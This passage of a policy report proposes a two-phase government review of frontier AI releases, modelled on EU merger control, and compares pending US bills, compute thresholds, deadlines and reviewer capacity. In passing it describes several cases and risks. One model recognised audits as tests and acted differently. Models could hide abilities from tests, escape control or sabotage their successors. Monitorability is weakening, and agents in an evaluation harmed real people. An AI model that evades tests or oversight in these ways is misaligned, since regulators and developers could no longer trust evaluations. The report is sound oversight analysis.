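| Access bill | Warner | Government access for 45 days | Blocked on 29 September 2026 |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff | Independent organisations verify; the developer needs approval before release | New in December 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies test models before internal or outside use; the Commerce Secretary can block release | Discussion draft; emergency powers almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |
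| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan | Independent organisations verify; the government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards | Revised version of a July 2026 bill |
| Senate negotiations | Thune, Cruz, Klobuchar | The government can block certain unsafe models; the developer can challenge this in federal court | No text published by mid-September |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to the EU's ban on closing a merger before clearance, since the developer would have to wait for a decision. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise what the administration already does. The SAFE AI Act would apply earlier, requiring a company to have a model tested before using it internally. Early testing matters if the main danger is a model that helps to build its successor or escapes its developer's control before release. The SAFE AI Act draft would also let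 CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain new capabilities. Hashim and colleagues considered it the strongest of the three bills but criticised its 18-month delay, which is a very long time at the current pace of AI progress.

The definitions in these bills will matter as much as the powers. The original text of *The Frontier Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) lists cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight among the risks it covers. It excludes information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, unless the only other source is another foundation model, meaning a general-purpose model of the same broad kind. Anthropic's defence of Fable, that rival models could do the same, would therefore probably not have qualified. The wording prevents developers from using each other's dangerous models as an excuse, but it could also lead the government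 to hold back a model that adds very little to what attackers already have.

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the executive branch temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. The Senate negotiators' plan to allow challenges in federal court would meet part of this demand.

### Short and long stages

No system now in use has a short first review that leads to a longer one only when officials have doubts. The American order comes closest. Its first step determines whether a model is covered, and only covered models go on to the access period of up to 30 days. But the order sets no deadline for the first step, and a model reaches the second because of its capabilities, whether or not anyone suspects that its safeguards are inadequate. This test is more like the turnover thresholds in EU merger review than the serious doubts that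 open Phase II.

GPT-5.6 had two stages of release, not of review. About 20 companies were already using the models while CAISI tested them, and nobody announced in advance what finding would extend the preview or how long an extension could last. The EU's notification duty and California's disclosure law include no review period before release. Warner's bill provided for a single 45-day period. Hashim and colleagues don't describe a split between short and long reviews in the other three bills, or say how long the reviews would last.

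The systems also lack a rule like the EU's, under which a merger counts as cleared if the Commission misses its deadline. Such a rule would have little effect under the June order and the EU AI Act, because developers can release a model without a decision. It would matter a great deal under the MONITOR Act, because a developer that needs approval cannot release its model until the regulator decides.

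## Applying the two-phase design to AI releases

Nobody seems to have published a proposal to review AI models the way the EU reviews mergers. The published analogies come from medicine and aviation. Carpenter (2024) explored whether advanced AI would suit the US Food and Drug Administration's approach to approving medicines, which requires a company to run experiments before it gets a licence. The fit was weak for several reasons, including that the product is hard to define and the harms are deeply uncertain.

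In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for federal testing. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) compares Anthropic's plan to the Federal Aviation Administration's testing of aircraft. Under that plan, the government could block or reverse releases that fail. OpenAI's plan would require an evaluation by CAISI before release, but CAISI could not block the release. As Khan describes them, neither plan starts with a short review and adds a long one only when officials have doubts. The design below is therefore this report's own analysis of how the EU rules might apply to AI releases. It changes the rules as little as possible at first, to make it easier to see where they fail.

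### The design

| Step | EU merger review | AI release review |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to notify | Turnover above a threshold | Training above 10²⁵ calculations, or a high score on a general test of ability |
| Waiting rule | No closing before clearance | No release before clearance |
| Simplified procedure | Market shares below published limits | Scores below published limits on every test of a dangerous ability |
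| Phase I | 25 working days, or 35 with remedies | The same |
| Test for opening Phase II | Serious doubts about competition | Serious doubts about catastrophic risk, given the safeguards |
| Phase II | 90 to 125 working days | The same |
| Typical remedy | Sale of a business | Stronger filters, or access for a few users first |

Training compute, the number of calculations used in training, determines which models are reviewed, as turnover does for mergers. This brings in many harmless models, which are then sorted by test scores, as mergers are by market shares. The authority could publish the limits and the procedure but keep the test questions secret.

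"Release" needs a broad definition. The abilities of AI systems increasingly come from the software around a model and the computing power that runs it, as well as from the model itself (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A developer that connects an old model to new tools may create a more dangerous product without training anything, so the duty to notify should cover major upgrades. It should also cover publication of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), because anyone who has the weights can run a copy.

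Officials need to know what harm to look for before they can have serious doubts about a release. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, published by the Office of Rep. Trahan, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

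That wording also solves a problem with the standard of proof at the end of Phase II, when the Commission can prohibit a merger only if harm is more likely than not. If the same rule applied to catastrophes, officials would have to clear a model with a 30% chance of helping to kill 50 people. Under the bill's definition, they would have to show that a material *risk* is more likely than not to exist. Congress would still have to say how large a risk is material.

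Suppose a developer notifies officials of a coding model. Over three weeks, testers find that it can turn browser flaws into working attacks, and that its filter stops only 90% of requests for them. Officials tell the developer about their doubts on working day 18. On day 20, the last day for an offer, the developer proposes a retrained filter, a ban on accounts that keep triggering the filter, and a first month in which only companies that repair software get access. The offer extends Phase I to day 35, and officials spend the extra two weeks trying to get past the new filter. If it holds, they clear the model in week 7 and can fine the developer if it breaks its promises. Otherwise, they open Phase II.

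Such offers might be too large or too small. In Garrod and Lyons's bargaining model, companies tend to offer too much when delay is costly, but are tempted to bluff by offering too little when officials are uncertain. Both conditions would probably hold for AI, and the model does not show which effect would be larger.

### Fifty releases a year

Khan counts roughly five frontier developers. If each made ten notifiable releases a year, including major upgrades, the authority would receive about 50 notifications a year. In 2020–24 the Commission opened Phase II for 1.6% of all notified deals, or about 8% of those outside the simplified procedure. The 1.6% share is the better guide if most of the 50 releases are routine upgrades, and the 8% share is better if the notification threshold already excludes the easy cases.

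| With 50 releases a year | Phase II share of 1.6% | Phase II share of 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Phase II investigations a year | 0.8 | 4 |
| Chance of a year with none | 45% | under 2% |
| Investigations in five years | 4 | 20 |
| Years needed to reach the Commission's 304 | 380 | 76 |

These numbers are too small to show whether officials choose well. If three of the first four investigations ended in remedies or a prohibition, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run rate would run from 19% to 99%. With sixteen out of twenty, it would narrow to 56% to 94%.

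Missed dangers would be even harder to count. If there were 50 releases a year and one in 50 were dangerous, there would be five dangerous releases in five years. The sharp screen in the earlier example, which caught 80% of harmful deals, would miss one of them, and the blunt screen, which caught 20%, would miss four. Some of those misses would cause no incident, or none that anyone could trace to the model. At 50 releases a year, an AI authority would need a century to make as many decisions as Duso and colleagues had for their regressions.

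AI reviewers have one advantage over economists, because they can retest a stored model, whereas nobody can observe what prices would have been without a merger. If someone invents a better test for help with biological weapons in 2028, the authority could run it on every model it has cleared and count the ones it should have held, provided it had required developers to keep copies. This would reveal errors much faster than waiting for accidents, but only for dangers that someone has thought to test.

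### Whether compute predicts ability

Market shares predict the Commission's concerns about mergers fairly well, but measures taken early in an AI model's training may do worse. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses one such measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist to use loss to pace AI development. Pretraining loss does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and solving science problems. The table shows how much this stage can add.

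| Models | Pretraining loss | Capability scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly identical | 130, 133 and 140 |
| GPT-4o and o3 | About the same | 127 and 149 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Better for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

The comparison of GPT-4o with o3 comes from Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), and the other two come from Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The scores are on Anthropic's internal index and are only roughly comparable because the tests used different settings, but a 22-point gap at equal loss is hard to explain by settings alone.

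Compute has a similar weakness. According to Radar Digital, Kaplan also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone can miss capable models. McCandlish said that an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, had escaped regulation for this reason. Anthropic had supported 10²⁶ as a starting point in California's law, but since June it has recommended 10²⁵, the figure the EU already uses. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, so the advice is not obviously self-serving.

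A lower threshold would not stay adequate for long. If training became three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today would take about 10²⁵ in two years.

This is a strong objection to using compute to decide which models get a close look. It matters less for deciding which developers must notify, since merger review uses turnover, which is also a rough guide. To catch capable models below the threshold, the authority would need a second trigger based on test scores, or a power to call models in, like the national powers to refer small mergers. Merger law also misses some deals. Tech Policy Press' *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure* describes deals that generally proceed without review because they give a company a lot of influence over an AI developer without amounting to legal control.

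Developers could also manipulate a threshold. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give a deliberately silly example for a threshold based on loss. A model that never produces the letter Z would have an infinitely bad score on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they would need to read the training code and data to find subtler ones. Test scores have the same weakness if a developer can train a model to hide an ability. As in the simplified merger procedure, the authority would therefore need a list of warning signs that return a model to normal review, such as a new training method or an unexplained fall in one score.

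### Reviews that outlast a model

The EU's deadlines are long by the standards of AI development. Willison (2026), a blogger who tracks new models, dates the first release of Anthropic's Fable 5 to 9 June 2026 and that of its successor, Fable 5.2, to around 10 November, about 22 weeks later. If Anthropic had submitted Fable 5 for review on 9 June instead of releasing it, a standard Phase I and Phase II would have ended on 17 November, about a week after Fable 5.2 came out. With all possible extensions, the review would have run into January 2027. Less than 12 weeks after releasing GPT-5.6 to the public, OpenAI had built GPT-6.1 Astra and decided not to release it.

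A developer stuck in Phase II could lose most of a model's commercial value while competitors kept launching. To avoid this, it would accept almost any condition in Phase I, including ones that did little for safety.

The legislature could set shorter deadlines, such as 10 working days for Phase I and 30 for Phase II. The longest ordinary review would then take eight weeks, or 36% of the interval between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2. Testers can run many automated tests at once and do not have to wait for hundreds of customers to answer questionnaires. The American reviews of GPT-5.6 and Fable each took less than three weeks, but both seem to have been fairly narrow, so they are weak evidence that eight weeks would be enough for a model with unfamiliar dangers.

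Two other changes would reduce the harm from delay. The authority could let selected partners use a model during Phase II, as the government did with GPT-5.6. When reviewing an upgrade, it could also start from its file on the previous model, since merger investigations tend to go faster when officials have recently studied the same industry.

Short deadlines may move the work to the period before filing, as they seem to have done in merger review. An AI authority with only 10 days would have good reason to ask for an early version of the model, and some early testing would be useful. But if pre-notification had no time limit, the published deadlines would be a poor guide to how long developers wait.

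### What reviewers can find out

Merger officials can question customers and rivals, but hardly anyone outside the developer has used an AI model before its release. Officials screening a release would therefore depend on the developer's account and their own tests.

Those tests may be getting less reliable. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks how easily a monitor, often a second AI model, can catch misbehaviour by reading a model's actions and written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical paper behind that report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

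A model may also recognise a test and act differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's own measurements, which examine the model's internals as well as its answers. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the model internally treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema objects, Anthropic did not estimate whether this made Mythos behave better or worse, or by how much.

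The error can be large. If a model would use a harmful shortcut in 10% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises half of the tests, officials will measure a rate of 5%. If it recognises nine in ten, they will measure 1%, which might be low enough for clearance. Tests of a model's abilities are probably less vulnerable than tests of its behaviour, because a model would have to fail on purpose to hide an ability.

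Merger officials have a comparable problem because companies know they are under review, so officials read board papers that managers wrote for other purposes. The nearest equivalent for AI would be records of the model's ordinary work inside the company, where it has less reason to suspect a test. Outsiders can get this kind of access, as the evaluation group METR did for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. An authority with legal powers could at least read and use such evidence in confidence, even if the public could not check its reasoning.

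In a limited release, early users could partly replace the customers and rivals that the Commission questions in a merger review. The jailbreak reports that led to Fable's withdrawal came within days of its public launch, so outside users can evidently find problems quickly. If 20 companies had access during Phase I, officials could question them. But these companies would have their own reasons to soften their criticism, since a critical one might lose early access to the next model.

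### The cost of a wrong clearance

Wrongly clearing a merger may raise prices for years, while wrongly clearing an AI model might help someone shut down a power grid or start an epidemic. Under the escalation rule from the error studies, Phase II is justified when the probability of harm exceeds *C*/*H*, so greater potential harm lowers the threshold for escalation. Suppose holding a leading model for eight weeks costs its developer and users $500 million.

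| Harm that Phase II would prevent | Lowest probability that justifies Phase II |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 50% |
| $50 billion | 1% |
| $500 billion | 0.1% |

At the bottom of the table, officials would have to send nearly all leading models to Phase II, because they could hardly be 99.9% sure that any of them was safe after a few weeks of testing. Phase I would no longer work as a screen, and the two-phase design would become a licensing system for those models. The top row shows that high stakes do not always justify a long review, because delaying a widely used model also does harm.

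If attackers can already get the same help from another model, Phase II may prevent little harm even when the possible catastrophe is enormous.

Whether officials can reverse a wrong clearance depends on how the developer releases the model. When the Commerce Department acted against Fable in June, it gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, and Anthropic disabled access, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). No competition authority could undo a merger that fast. Disabling a model does not repair the damage it has already done, but it limits the harm from a wrong clearance. If the developer publishes the weights, it cannot disable the copies people have already downloaded.

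The two kinds of release therefore need different treatment. A developer could first notify the model as a hosted service, running on the developer's own computers, and notify the weights separately some months later, when officials would know how people had misused the service. Separate notification would burden open-source developers more than others, and would protect the public only if developers in other countries did not publish equally capable weights in the meantime.

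### When officials miss the deadline

Under OpenAI's plan, a developer could release its model if CAISI had not finished its review by the deadline, a default much like the EU's. Khan concludes that the requirement would constrain developers only in proportion to CAISI's capacity to review models.

That capacity is small. *Check Before Launch*, a paper from the American think tank Third Way, puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and calls it too small for systematic assessment. If CAISI spent its whole budget on 50 releases, it would have $300,000 for each. Assuming a price of a dollar per chip-hour, the 700,000 chip-hours OpenAI used to look for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 would alone cost more than twice that.

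Staffing would be another limit. Four teams that each spend five weeks on a model can review about 42 models a year. If there were 50 releases, around eight would go through because their reviews were unfinished, and more would if several developers launched in the same month.

An authority may also have to stop testing. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its evaluation work only around the end of September, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If models had counted as cleared after 25 working days, a developer that notified at the start of the pause could have released a model with powerful hacking abilities after little or no testing of them.

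If silence instead kept a model on hold, officials could block it by doing nothing. In Phase I, silence could mean clearance, since officials who have doubts can open Phase II in time. In Phase II, where they have explained their doubts in writing, silence could extend the hold for a fixed period, such as 20 working days, after which a court would decide whether it continues. A filing fee could pay for more testers. Even $2 million per release would be small compared with the cost of a few weeks' delay, and 50 releases a year would bring in $100 million. Smaller developers might need an exemption.

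### Use inside the company before release

Merger control stops companies from closing a deal, and most of the harm from a merger can begin only after closing. An AI model may become dangerous before release, while its developer is still testing it or using it internally. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks are now emerging earlier, during development. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems that increasingly help to build their successors. A model could escape its developer's control, or quietly introduce a flaw into the next model, months before anyone notifies a regulator of a release.

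A ban on release during Phase II could even widen the gap between companies and the public, because the developer can still use the model for research. Larsen and colleagues note that delays in release build up an "overhang" of abilities that exist but that outsiders do not yet have. When the ban ends, the public and its defences face a larger jump in abilities than they would have without the delay.

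The legislature could require review earlier, as the SAFE AI Act would by requiring tests before internal use. But a developer may train dozens of versions between two public releases. If each of five companies began using 30 new versions a year internally, the authority would receive 150 notifications instead of 50, most of them for models that nobody outside the company would see. Limiting notification to versions clearly more capable than the company's last cleared model could reduce that number, but someone would have to test every version to know which ones qualify.

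Continuous supervision seems better suited to this problem than a review with a start and an end. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access to its internal processes and data. It also proposes to publish how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. These are the company's own promises, and AISI says it does not seek to impose requirements on developers. Bank regulators supervise banks continuously and also approve particular transactions. An AI authority could do the same, using the two-phase review only for releases.

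### Voluntary review, licensing or two phases

In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) argue that the administration has no authority to make vetting compulsory but can build a voluntary system with the existing tools of CAISI and CISA, the federal cyber-defence agency. Supporters of voluntary review also argue that evaluators learn more from developers who cooperate. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) contrasts CAISI's collaboration and technical work with the EU's emphasis on compliance and penalties. A developer that fears a prohibition may well show officials only what the law requires. Khan notes that there are no agreed ways to measure even cyber and biological abilities, let alone loss of control, so a binding test adopted now might measure the wrong thing.

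The James Madison Institute also raises a political objection: a government that can hold up a developer's revenue can demand concessions, and these can spread from safety to what a model may say. This is a serious objection to any compulsory review, including one with two phases, but it also applies to the voluntary system. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) observed after Fable's withdrawal that companies need to keep the government happy even though the rules are officially voluntary.

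Some supporters of regulation would require much less than pre-release review. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report on the state laws in California, New York and Illinois, calls compulsory transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Disclosure would give outsiders much of the evidence needed for later screening, but it would not stop a dangerous release.

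The first argument for licensing every advanced model is that there are few of them. The Commission needs a quick first phase because it receives almost 400 deals a year, most of them harmless. With 50 AI releases, some of them possibly catastrophic, a government could study each one in depth instead of relying on a first impression. Third Way points out that the United States already vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public. Hashim and colleagues explain that the MONITOR Act would create such a system for AI.

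Licensing would be more burdensome than one might expect from the small number of releases. If every release had an 18-week review, about 17 reviews would be under way at any time, compared with about six under the two-phase design with EU deadlines and a Phase II share of 8%. Most of the extra work would go into routine upgrades of models that officials already know. Khan also warns that compulsory audits and evaluations can work like a tollbooth for a start-up entering the frontier tier, and a long licence procedure would make entry harder still. A licence also means little unless a test can show that a model is safe, and AI regulators have no test as well established as the clinical trials that drug regulators use.

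The best case for the two-phase design is that it addresses the main weaknesses of voluntary review and licensing. Compared with voluntary review, it gives the government a clear power to stop a dangerous release, and it gives developers a deadline for the decision, written reasons for it and the right to challenge it in court. War on the Rocks, a national security publication, calls for much the same protections, with Congress creating a review body and narrow emergency powers, subject to strict time limits and judicial review, and leaving the burden of proof with the government. Compared with licensing, the two-phase design clears routine upgrades in a few weeks, so testers can concentrate on the models that worry them. Developers could also shorten their wait by building good safeguards before they file.

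The two-phase design depends on Phase I identifying the risky cases. The Commission can sort mergers in 25 days because market shares, entry barriers and customers' answers give it a fair idea of which ones may harm competition. If a few weeks of tests can do the same for AI models, the design would save a lot of time with little loss of safety. If they can't, officials will clear dangerous models, and customers may trust those models more because the government reviewed them.
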